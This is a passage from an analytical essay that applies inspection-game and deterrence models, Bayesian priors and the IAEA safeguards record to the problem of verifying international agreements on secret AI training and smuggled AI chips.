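They describe one outcome of their example as tragic. The state has not built a bomb, the intelligence system correctly reports this, and the rival attacks anyway, with a probability of 37.5%. The rival is reasoning correctly. It knows that most closed states in this situation are building bombs, and one report that is right 80% of the time isn't enough to outweigh that.

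Better intelligence also makes states less willing to accept inspection. When intelligence is 80% accurate, a closed state without a bomb faces an attack half the time, for an expected loss of 0.025. Some states would lose only 0.015 by opening, so they open. At 90% accuracy, the expected loss from an attack is about 0.005, and no state opens. Treating a refusal of inspectors as a sign of guilt would therefore be partly right at 80% and wrong at 90%, where innocent states refuse as readily as guilty ones.

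In a later model by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, a state without a bomb may also refuse because it wants to provoke an attack and so win support at home and abroad.

### More than one suspect

A hidden training cluster in a third country, or a batch of smuggled chips, might belong to any of several governments or companies. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study this attribution problem for cyberattacks. Their model has one defender and any number of potential attackers, and an attacker who gets an opportunity to attack decides whether to use it. The defender sees a noisy signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible, and may retaliate against one or more suspects. It gains a little by punishing the attacker and loses by punishing an innocent suspect.

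The defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or blame the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders taking data from military computers and at first blamed Iraq. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, before learning that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

Attackers in the model affect one another only by changing how suspicious the others look. Suppose an inspector finds a hidden cluster that must belong to state A or state B, and nothing about it points to either. If A runs such clusters 4% of the time and B 1% of the time, the probability that the cluster is B's is about 20%. If A becomes more aggressive and its rate rises to 9%, that probability falls to about 10%. An inspector with an action threshold of 15% would then no longer respond against B. A's aggression therefore makes it safer for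 B to cheat, and B's cheating in turn makes A look slightly less suspicious. Despite this feedback, the model has a single equilibrium, in which each state's probability of attacking depends on the gains and vulnerabilities of all the states and on the quality of the signals.

States already exploit this effect. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues criticise American strategy for focusing on China and Russia. They argue that neglecting other attackers encourages those attackers, whose activity then gives China and Russia more cover. A bilateral AI agreement would have a similar weakness. If the United States and China ignored hidden clusters in other countries, each could plausibly blame someone else for its own hidden clusters.

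Better attribution does not always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does replacing wrong identifications, even with missed attacks. But detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify can weaken deterrence, as can demanding too much certainty. Baliga and colleagues show that extra information can leave the defender worse off even with a single suspect, so better detectors do not always bring the benefit they did in the earlier examples.

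The running example, in which the alarm occurs in 60% of violations and 5% of compliant cases, can reproduce this effect. Suppose a new test divides these same alarms into strong ones, which occur in 20% of violations and 0.1% of compliant cases, and weak ones, which occur in 40% and 4.9%. The inspector now has strictly more information, but strong alarms occur in too few violations to deter the state on their own, so the inspector must also respond to some weak ones. A weak alarm is only 8.2 times as probable under violation as under compliance, compared with 12 times for the undivided alarm. The equilibrium violation probability therefore rises from 0.92% to 1.3%, and the inspector's expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.12.

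A defender that can commit to a policy in advance can deter more, but Baliga and colleagues find that it should not promise harsher retaliation after every signal, and may do better to retaliate less after the most ambiguous ones. It should reserve extra severity for the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. They also find that adding a milder means of retaliation can undermine deterrence, which is a caution for AI agreements that rely on site visits and other mild first steps.

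### Showing restraint with a decisive lead

A rival may also have to judge how a state would use powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine that the United States is on course to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They stress that this advantage may not be technically possible. But other governments may attack to prevent it if they fear it enough, so the United States would want to convince them that it would not threaten their survival.

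Their signalling games have two players, a leader and a rival. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. The leader first chooses a signal, such as a public promise or a costly gesture. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A restrained leader gains nothing from exploiting it.

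Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominating it. The rival then prefers war if the probability of domination is above 10%. The four kinds of signal in the paper differ in when the leader bears a loss and whether that loss depends on the leader's later conduct.

A *sunk cost* is a payment that the leader makes at once and never recovers. It fails here as a signal of restraint because an aggressive leader is willing to pay more than a restrained one. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 60, since avoiding the war also lets it dominate. An aggressive leader would therefore copy any payment that a restrained one would make. *Instalment costs*, which the leader pays later whatever it does, fail for the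 same reason.

*Tying hands* means arranging to suffer a penalty only if one breaks the promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive leader will keep its word. Both types of leader make the promise, so the rival doesn't learn which type it faces, but it has no reason to attack either one. A *reducible cost* works similarly. The leader gives something up in advance and gets it back if it keeps its word. It might, for example, keep many AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them, and use them remotely in the meantime.

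A large enough cost is hard to find. Voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments may be unable to punish a state that dominates them. If powerful AI greatly enriches the leader, a deposit that looks enormous today may become trivial. An aggressive leader might also take the chips back by force.

Patell and Guest add that a restrained leader may later turn aggressive or lose office. The rival refrains from war only if the probability of such a change is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination, which is 10% with the figures above. This limit matters when the rival relies on the leader's character. A loss of 50 for breaking the promise would also restrain the successor, unless the successor valued domination at more than 50.

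The task becomes easier if the rival doubts that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader would gain it if it is possible, and a 20% chance that the leader would then exploit it. The rival then puts the probability of domination at 5% and does not attack, even if no signal is credible.

To trust a guarantee about how a leader's AI systems will behave, a rival has to verify that the systems it knows about lack the ability or the tendency to help with domination, and that no others exist. Patell and Guest consider both difficult, and the second may require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the leader's territory to rule out secret data centres. A government could keep every promise about its declared models while secretly training an unrestricted one, so the rival can trust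 a signal of restraint only to the extent that it can detect hidden training.

### What a strike can remove

The strategic logic of these models applies whatever the weapon. A state that might secretly train a frontier model has the same reason to be unpredictable as one that might build a bomb, and a rival that cannot reliably detect the attempt has the same reason to act on suspicion. The effect of one suspect's conduct on other suspects also applies to AI, since it requires only evidence that could point to more than one suspect.

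The numbers, however, depend on what an attack achieves. In the bomb example, a successful attack gives the rival 0.7 and leaves the builder with nothing. Destroying a data centre during a training run could have a similar effect, at least until the state found more chips, but destroying it after the run may achieve very little.

If an attack on a builder were worth only 0.35 to the rival instead of 0.7, the probability of building at 90% accuracy would rise from 11% to 20%, because the rival would want to be surer before attacking. The state's own payoffs could change much more. An innocent state in the example gets at most 0.15, so if a state that had completed its model kept something worth more than that after an attack, it would build every time, however good the rival's intelligence. The relevant accuracy is therefore that of the evidence available before the run ends, which may be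 much lower than a long investigation could eventually reach.

Jelnov and colleagues also assume that the state cannot influence the intelligence reports. But a state that trained AI in secret would choose its method and scale partly to avoid detection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how a state might do this despite a proposed security device that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips. The state might divert chips from legitimate data centres and tamper with them, manufacture chips without the device, or stockpile chips that the rules allow. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for such schemes, and retaliation to deter those that can be detected.

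In one check that Aarne and Petrie propose, inspectors would examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Aarne and Petrie note that training a forbidden model would require many compromised chips, whereas stealing an existing model might require only one.

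The option of proving one's innocence changes most. In the bomb model, a state that opens its facilities removes all doubt. A state accused of secret training could open every data centre it had declared, but its rival might still suspect that it had others, and opening them might expose valuable technical secrets. Even a state with nothing to hide would therefore have less reason to offer access than it does in the model.

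## The Bayesian objection and states with unknown motives

Bayesian critics of game theory argue that a rational inspector need not derive the probability of cheating from an equilibrium. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player needs only a belief about what the opponent will do, which need not match an equilibrium, and should then choose the action with the best expected result. An inspector who thinks there is a 5% chance that the state is cheating, and therefore answers every alarm, is not being irrational, even though the equilibrium probability in the running example is 0.92%.

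Spohn takes the same view in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, arguing that other people are a complicated part of the outer world, so a player should assign probabilities to their actions as to any other uncertain event and then maximise expected utility. The inspector's 10% action threshold came from this kind of calculation. Levi (1998) notes in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that Kadane and Larkey saw that players who all reasoned this way could finish a game without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other standard solution.

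The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He objected that Kadane and Larkey were discarding the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He also thought their advice was empty, because telling a player to act on his subjective probabilities without telling him how to choose them only tells him to do "whatever he thinks best".

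### What rationality rules out

How much an inspector learns from knowing that the state is rational depends on the game. Liu and Xiong (2017), in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities*, defend a middle position based on *rationalizability*, a concept Bernheim and Pearce proposed separately in 1984. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponent that gives weight only to actions the opponent could justify in the same way. Rationalizability uses all the information Harsanyi mentioned, but it doesn't require anyone's belief to be correct.

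In the running example, knowing only the payoffs and that both sides are rational rules out almost nothing. The state might cheat because it expects the inspector to ignore alarms. The inspector might ignore alarms because it expects the state to comply. The state might comply because it expects the inspector to respond in any case, and the inspector might do that because it expects the state to cheat. These reasons form a loop, so all these actions are rationalizable, and the inspector can hold any prior from 0 to 100%. The equilibrium figure of 0.92% also requires each side to be right about the other, an assumption Liu and Xiong consider extremely stringent.

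Kadane and Larkey are more convincing than Harsanyi on whether rationality requires an equilibrium, but his complaint about the missing advice is harder to answer. Sugden (1991) describes the underlying puzzle, which is that a player in game theory must treat the opponent's acts as states of nature while recognising that the opponent is rational too. Kadane and Larkey acknowledged that guessing what the other side thinks one will do might lead to an infinite regress. Their theory permits a prior of 5%, but an inspector who holds it should be able to explain why a state that expects every alarm to be answered would still cheat one time in twenty.

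### Modelling the state's decision

*Adversarial risk analysis* is an attempt to supply that explanation without assuming an equilibrium. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks developed it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009) for problems such as counterterrorism, combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. The analyst, who advises only one side, writes down the opponent's decision problem, puts probabilities on whatever is unknown in it, and works out how often the opponent would choose to attack, rather than estimating that likelihood directly.

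Suppose the inspector in the running example thinks there is a 97% chance that the state would gain 2 from undetected cheating and a 3% chance that it would gain 8. Whatever the state's gain, the inspector also thinks there is a 95% chance that the state expects it to answer every alarm and a 5% chance that the state expects it to answer only half.

A state that would gain 8 cheats whether it expects the inspector to answer every alarm or only half. Even if every alarm is answered, the state's expected gain from cheating is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8. A state that would gain 2 complies if it expects an answer to every alarm, but cheats if it expects an answer to only half, because its expected gain is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2. The probability of cheating is therefore 3% plus 5% of 97%, or 7.9%, and an alarm raises it to 51%. With more unknowns, an analyst would draw thousands of combinations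 of their values at random and count how often the state cheats.

Other officials can dispute the reasons behind this prior one at a time. The prior also shows how the inspector's own conduct affects the probability of cheating. At 7.9%, the inspector should answer every alarm. If the state learned this, it would still cheat only if it stood to gain 8, so the probability would fall to 3%.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues show in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that this agreement with game theory holds generally when the opponent sees the defender's choice before acting. Their method then gives the same answer as the standard equilibrium for games with incomplete information. The answers can differ when the two sides choose without seeing each other's decision.

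*Concept uncertainty* is uncertainty about how the opponent makes decisions. The opponent might look for an equilibrium, follow a habit, or reason a fixed number of steps ahead. When payoffs are known, reasoning a fixed number of steps ahead makes the prior very unstable. Suppose the state gains 2 and starts by assuming that the inspector ignores alarms, so it cheats. An inspector who foresees this responds to alarms, a state that foresees the response complies, and an inspector who foresees the compliance ignores alarms again. The prior probability of cheating therefore jumps between 100% and 0% depending on how many steps ahead the inspector thinks the state looks. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two steps ahead outside highly structured games such as chess, but in this example one step more or less reverses the forecast.

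An analyst can average over such possibilities. If the state is equally likely to follow the equilibrium (0.92%), to cheat out of habit at a rate of 5%, or to comply because it expects an answer to every alarm, the prior is 2.0%. In this case a rough guess is enough, because the inspector should answer alarms whether the true rate is 2% or 7.9%. Banks and colleagues admit that every version of the method takes considerable effort, and some of the inputs, such as what the other government expects one's own to do, are at least as hard to assess as the chance of cheating.

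### Equilibrium as a pair of beliefs

The two approaches are closer than the 1982 exchange suggests, because an equilibrium can consist of beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a mixed strategy as one player's uncertainty about the other's definite choice, so neither player has to randomize. On this reading, 0.92% is the probability the inspector assigns to the state cheating, and 56% is the probability the state assigns to the inspector being willing to answer an alarm.

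Aumann and Brandenburger prove that, with two players, such beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of cheating at 5% and the state expects the inspector to answer 70% of alarms. The state would then lose 0.52 on average by cheating and 0.035 by complying, so it will comply. An inspector who knows the state's payoffs and expectation can work this out, and must abandon the 5% estimate. If the inspector lowers its estimate to zero, the state will know this and can no longer expect it to answer any alarms. The only beliefs that both sides can hold while knowing the other's are a 0.92% chance of cheating and a 56% chance that an alarm is answered.

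The theorem requires less than many game theorists had supposed, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work. Two players do not need *common knowledge*, in which each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Three or more players do need common knowledge of their beliefs about each other. They must also have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Several governments watching the same suspect would seldom have a common prior, since one may trust the suspect less than another does even with the same information.

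These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players might reach an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that the conditions no longer guarantee equilibrium if any of them is dropped or much weakened. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of this literature, concludes that such justifications of Nash equilibrium are unsatisfactory, partly because the common prior is questionable.

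In treaty inspection, the hardest condition to meet is that each side must know the other's beliefs. The state would have to know the inspector's estimate of the chance that it is cheating, which an intelligence service would normally keep secret. The inspector would have to know how resolute the state thinks the inspector is. If either is unsure, the argument for moving the inspector from 5% to 0.92% no longer holds.

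### States that never randomise

If the state makes a definite choice, the inspector's uncertainty must come from something it doesn't know about the state. Harsanyi built a framework for this in 1967 and 1968, in which a player with private information is one of several possible *types*. In an inspection game, each type is a possible version of the state with its own gains and losses, and only the state knows which type it is.

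In 1973 Harsanyi used types to explain mixed strategies. Suppose the state's gain from undetected cheating lies between 1.9 and 2.1, with every value equally likely. Let g be the gain and r the share of alarms that the inspector answers. The state then cheats if

g − 0.6r(g + 4) > −0.05r

where the left side is what it expects from cheating and the right side what it expects from complying. Rearranging gives a cut-off:

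g > 2.35r/(1 − 0.6r)

In equilibrium the inspector answers 58% of alarms, which makes the cut-off gain 2.098. The 0.92% of types with a larger gain always cheat, and the rest always comply. If the gain instead lies between 1.99 and 2.01, the inspector answers 56.5% of alarms, and as the range shrinks this share approaches 56.3%, its value in the original equilibrium. The violation probability is 0.92% throughout.

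The same device removes the need for the inspector to randomise. If the inspector's loss from a needless response varies slightly around 1, and only the inspector knows its exact value, it responds to alarms when the loss is smaller and ignores them when the loss is larger. By Harsanyi's *purification theorem*, small private variations in payoffs can reproduce the mixed equilibria of almost any game.

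This answers the earlier complaint that an indifferent state has no reason to cheat 0.92% of the time. Each type now has a reason for what it does, though often a weak one. A state with the highest possible gain, 2.1, expects to be only about 0.001 better off by cheating, and any consideration missing from the model could outweigh that. The theorem also assumes that the two sides' private variations are independent. They might not be with AI, because news that made a frontier model look more powerful would raise both the state's gain from training one secretly and the inspector's loss from missing it.

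### The deterrence cut-off

Governments' motives probably vary far more than this. When the range of gains is wide, some types may cheat even if the inspector responds to every alarm.

The cut-off for such types follows from comparing their two options. A state that cheats escapes 40% of the time and gains g, and loses 4 the other 60% of the time. A state that complies loses 1 in the 5% of cases that produce a false alarm. Cheating is better if

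0.4g − 0.6 × 4 > −0.05 × 1

0.4g > 2.35

g > 5.875

Answering every alarm therefore deters all types with a gain below 5.875 but none with a higher gain. If an inspector cannot commit to a rule, the probability of a violation depends on the share of types above this cut-off.

Suppose this share is 3%. If the inspector answers every alarm, those types cheat and all the others comply, so the violation probability is 3%. An alarm raises the odds of a violation from 3:97 to 36:97, a probability of 27%. This is well above the action threshold of 10%, so the inspector prefers to keep answering alarms. Without an alarm the probability is 1.3%, so the inspector prefers to wait. Neither the inspector nor any type of state would do better by changing course, so this is an equilibrium.

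If only 0.5% of types are above the cut-off, answering every alarm is not an equilibrium. An alarm would raise the probability of cheating to just 5.7%, so the inspector would prefer to ignore it. The inspector therefore answers fewer alarms, which lowers the cut-off and leads more types to cheat, until the violation probability reaches 0.92% and the inspector is indifferent between answering an alarm and ignoring it. The violation probability is therefore the larger of 0.92% and the share of types that would cheat even if every alarm were answered.

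The rule holds for shares up to 20.9%. Above that, the inspector starts responding even without an alarm, which deters some of the remaining types and keeps the violation probability at 20.9%. The table assumes that types above the cut-off gain 8 and the rest gain 2.

| Share of types above the cut-off | Inspector's rule | Violation probability | Posterior after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | answer 56% of alarms | 0.92% | 10% |
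| 0.5% | answer 56% of alarms | 0.92% | 10% |
| 3% | answer every alarm | 3% | 27% |
| 10% | answer every alarm | 10% | 57% |
| 40% | answer every alarm and respond to 22% of silences | 20.9% | 76% |

When the inspector is uncertain about the gain, the violation probability can take values between 0.92% and 20.9%, which it cannot do when the inspector knows the gain exactly. The two sides also need to know less about each other. In the middle rows the inspector isn't indifferent between its options, so it needs only a rough idea of the share, and the state needs to know only that the inspector responds to alarms.

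The 20.9% bound depends on the assumption that every state would be deterred if a response were certain. Some types of state, such as one with a copy of its finished model in a safe place, might cheat whatever the inspector did. If they made up half of all types, the probability of a violation would be at least 50%.

Several earlier results change once the share above the cut-off exceeds 0.92%. One is that harsher penalties now reduce cheating. If the loss from being caught doubles from 4 to 8, the cut-off rises to 11.875. A state that would gain 8 then complies, and the violation probability falls from 3% to 0.92%. Tsebelis's argument that penalties affect only the inspector does not apply here, because it requires the inspector to be indifferent, and an inspector who sees a 27% chance of a violation after an alarm is not indifferent.

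A better detector also no longer has to leave alarms as ambiguous as before, but it makes them more conclusive only if the violators it catches are ones it could not deter. With a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the cut-off rises to 35.9. If the 3% of types above the old cut-off would gain 8 from cheating, the new detector deters them. The violation probability then falls to 0.12%, and an alarm raises it to 10%. If they would gain 50, they still cheat, and an alarm raises the probability of a violation to 74%.

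The inspector's losses matter less than before, unless they are large. If the inspector lost 101 instead of 11 from an undetected violation, the lower limit on cheating would fall from 0.92% to 0.08%, which makes no difference when alarms cannot deter 3% of types. But the upper limit would also fall, from 20.9% to 2.3%, so the inspector would respond to some silences and the violation probability would settle at 2.3%.

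### Announcing a rule to an unknown state

In a 1991 paper, Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir extended inspector leadership to incomplete information, where the inspector can commit to a rule but does not know the state's type. The inspector then has to decide which types are worth deterring.

In the running example, the value of a binding announcement depends heavily on the share of types above the cut-off. If that share is 0.5%, the inspector can promise to answer slightly more than 56% of alarms. All the types that gain 2 then comply, and only the 0.5% above the cut-off cheat. The violation probability falls from 0.92% to 0.5%, and the inspector's expected loss falls from 0.101 to 0.068. The violation probability can no longer reach zero, as it did when the inspector knew that the state would gain 2.

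At 3%, the inspector would answer every alarm even without a commitment, because alarms are now credible evidence, and its expected loss is 0.22 either way. In the leadership models, the problem was that the inspector knows every alarm is false. That problem disappears here because some types do cheat.

At 10%, a binding rule could help again, but only by threatening more. To deter a state that would gain 8, the inspector has to answer every alarm and also respond to 22% of silences. Let t be that share. The state is indifferent when

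0.4(1 − t) × 8 − (0.6 + 0.4t) × 4 = −(0.05 + 0.95t)

and this gives t = 0.22. Nobody then cheats, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.26, compared with 0.61 if it answers alarms only. With these payoffs the harsher rule has the lower expected loss once the share passes 3.8%. An inspector without a commitment would not respond to silence until the share passed 20.9%, because it considers only whether the state in front of it is cheating and ignores the states its rule would discourage.

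This rule would be hard to put in a treaty. A state that always complied would face a response in 26% of situations, usually with no evidence against it, and would lose five times as much as under a rule that responded only to alarms. The states most likely to refuse such terms are those that do not intend to cheat and have little to gain from the agreement, so the inspector might be left with a worse mix of types than before.

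### Motives in place of conduct

With types, the inspector estimates the probability that the state's gain exceeds 5.875 and derives the probability of cheating from it, whereas the Bayesian inspector of 1982 estimated the probability of cheating directly. Since being caught loses the state 4, the gain exceeds 5.875 roughly when the government values an undetected training run at more than one and a half times what it would lose by being caught. Okada draws a related distinction in the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's monograph. If the inspector presumes a violation and only wants to detect it quickly, its best strategy depends on technical parameters such as detection probabilities. To know whether the state will be deterred, the inspector also needs political parameters, namely the state's utilities.

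A state's type can include its beliefs as well as the value it places on winning, as in Aumann and Brandenburger, and its belief about the detector can matter as much as its ambition. If the state thinks the detection probability is 30% instead of 60%, the cut-off falls from 5.875 to 1.6, which is below the running example's ordinary gain of 2. Types can also represent uncertainty about resources, as in McCann and Dahan (2025), where an adversary hides illegal items across several locations and neither the adversary nor the inspector is sure what resources the other has. A state that could spread its chips widely enough to cut the detection probability to 40% would have a cut-off of 2.6. An inspector may therefore face a greater risk from a moderately ambitious government that hides well, or thinks it does, than from a more ambitious one that expects the detector to work.

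Past conduct is only indirect evidence of a state's motives. A state that would gain 2 from cheating and one that would gain 5 both comply while the inspector answers every alarm, so their records look the same. If the inspector relaxed because of years of compliance and answered only 80% of alarms, the cut-off above which a state cheats would fall to 3.6. The state that would gain 5 would then cheat, though its motives had not changed, while the other would still comply.

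## What a prior on secret AI training can rest on

An analyst can learn little from a state's own record about how it would behave under different inspection, so they may look at how other states have behaved under comparable agreements. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has one of the longest records. All its members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material under a system called *safeguards*.

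### Six findings in fifty years

*IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) lists six states that the agency has found in non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). The agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, so the total is still six states. About 185 states have made the promise, so 3.2% of them have been found in non-compliance.

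These are decisions by the Board, which can miss violations or decline to call them non-compliance. Carlson explains that the Board may report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, and that international bodies usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities. That standard requires a posterior above 50%, while the inspector in the running example responds at 10%. An alarm that raised the probability of cheating from 5% to 39% would justify a response from that inspector but not a finding by the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* adds that breaches by South Korea and Egypt were effectively non-compliance, although the Board never said so. Including them raises the number to eight.

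Other violations may still be unknown. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret programme before 1991, as Rockwood, a former head of non-proliferation in its legal office, recalls in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In Romania, a new government reported the old regime's breaches, and Libya admitted to its weapons programme. If only 60% of violators are known, the true number is ten.

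The choice of comparison group matters more than these corrections. Most members of the treaty lack either a strong reason to want a nuclear weapon or the industry to make one. There is no agreed list of states with both motive and means, so the two smaller groups below are illustrations. Each illustration assumes that every violator belongs to the smaller group.

| Comparison group | 6 violators | 8 violators | 10 violators |
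|---|---|---|---|
| All 185 states | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| 60 states | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| 30 states | 20% | 27% | 33% |

An analyst who picks the smaller group after learning who cheated can easily overestimate the rate of cheating. The analyst may infer that Libya had a strong motive from the fact that it had a weapons programme, and leave out a state with an equally strong motive that never acted on it. Even with the right group, six cases are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval around 6 in 30 runs from about 8% to 39%.

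The rates in the table also cover about fifty years, but the inspector needs the probability that a state is cheating now. If each of the six violations lasted ten years, an average of 1.2 states were in violation at any time. That is 0.65% of all 185 states, or 4% of a group of 30. The record can therefore support priors ranging from so low that the inspector ignores alarms to so high that it responds without them.

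None of these rates transfers directly to AI, because they depend on how well nuclear inspection works. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that the odds of undetected proliferation were low after the Cold War because fissile material is hard to obtain and large nuclear plants are easy to see. States adapt to these odds. While detection is strong, some build up legal capabilities and put off deciding whether to make a weapon, but they may switch to a secret programme if detection weakens. A state that complied with nuclear safeguards might therefore cheat on an AI agreement whose inspectors could see less.

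The United States and China are also missing from the comparison group, since the treaty recognises both as nuclear powers. The best-known precedent for a great power is the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept a large secret programme, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. That convention had no inspectors, however, so the case only shows what one great power did when it had little fear of detection.

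### Iraq in 2003

A past violation is a good reason to raise the prior for the same state, but a high prior can make later evidence almost irrelevant. In 2002 the American government wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors went back and found no sign that it was. According to Rockwood, the agency told the Security Council that it could not prove a negative but could still conclude with a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not resumed the programme.

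Suppose an analyst starts with a prior of 90%, and each search has the error rates of the running example. One search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a programme only to 79%. Six such searches would be needed to bring the probability below the 10% action threshold, and they would have to be independent. Repeated visits to the same declared sites are not independent. An analyst with a prior of 5% would need only one such search to confirm that waiting was right.

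So far this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and the prior might have been reasonable, but it becomes a problem when it also determines how the analyst reads the evidence. The presidential commission that reviewed the American intelligence concluded in 2005 that analysts had been too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions. An analyst who is sure that a government is hiding something may also assume that it hides it well. If the analyst assumes that a search would detect only 10% of programmes, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a search that finds nothing lowers a prior of 90% by only half a percentage point. That may be correct for a very skilled evader, but the analyst needs separate evidence that the government is that skilled.

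Ambiguous reports can do even more damage. Suppose an analyst who puts the probability of a violation at 70% receives five reports, each as likely under compliance as under violation. The reports should not change the probability, but if the analyst reads each one as slightly incriminating, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it will rise to 95%. The analyst has then counted the same suspicion six times, once in the prior and once in each report. Many signs of hidden AI training, such as a steady power load or a batch of missing chips, could be misread in the same way. An inspector could guard against this by getting likelihood ratios from technical staff who do not know which state is under suspicion.

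### The dispute over state-specific factors

An international inspectorate might not be allowed to hold different expectations of different states. For its first two decades of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA mostly checked declared material one facility at a time, and the type of facility determined how much it checked. After the discovery in Iraq, it began to assess each state as a whole. From 2002 it tailored inspections for states where it had found no sign of undeclared material. If it was satisfied that such a state was not secretly reprocessing spent fuel, for example, it could visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times.

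The agency then planned to extend this *state-level concept* to every state, and in 2012 Russia objected. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012) reported that Russia called the approach discriminatory, and that Argentina and Brazil were also in dispute with the agency. Rockwood found Russia's challenge surprising, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear power, was not subject to the same inspections. Other states shared some of Russia's concerns, including the fear that the agency would judge them politically and subjectively.

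The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) answered with a list of six *state-specific factors*:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state
- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
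- the agency's ability to carry out certain measures there
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of working in the state

The agency also promised uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. This did not satisfy the Russian representative, Grigory Berdennikov, whose speech that October appears in Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014). He welcomed an assurance that the factors would exclude political considerations, but called the last two factors subjective because they rested on the agency's opinion. He also warned that interested parties could supply false allegations. He argued that if the agency used information from outside its inspections, it should disclose where the information came from and defend it before the Board.

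Whatever Russia's motives, the complaint about experience has a statistical basis. Suppose two states both comply, but the agency distrusts one of them and inspects it four times a year instead of once. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per inspection, the distrusted state will average two false alarms in ten years and the other 0.5. An agency that counted alarms without dividing by the number of inspections would conclude that its distrust was justified.

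Inspecting every state identically also has a drawback, because it uses up visits on states that have given no cause for concern, and the IAEA had a growing workload and a static budget. As a compromise, the six factors cover what a state can do and how it treats inspectors, but not its motives, which largely determine whether it will cheat. An AI inspectorate built on this model would leave the most important part of the prior to national governments, which can hold suspicions in private.

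The argument continued at the treaty's 2026 review conference, where Russia said in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* that state-level approaches remained "merely an experiment" and invoked the presumption of innocence. That presumption makes more sense as a rule about how strong the evidence must be before anyone imposes a penalty than as a prior of zero. A prior of zero would make inspection pointless, because no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero.

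### Smuggled chips

AI has no treaty record, and the nearest substitute is the evasion of American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

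Epoch estimated the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of that total. Epoch then lowered the total to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one sells, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median estimates were about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

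The largest source of uncertainty in Epoch's estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch assumed a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 known smuggled chips would imply a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. The nuclear count has the same weakness, since any estimate of undetected violators depends on an assumed detection rate.

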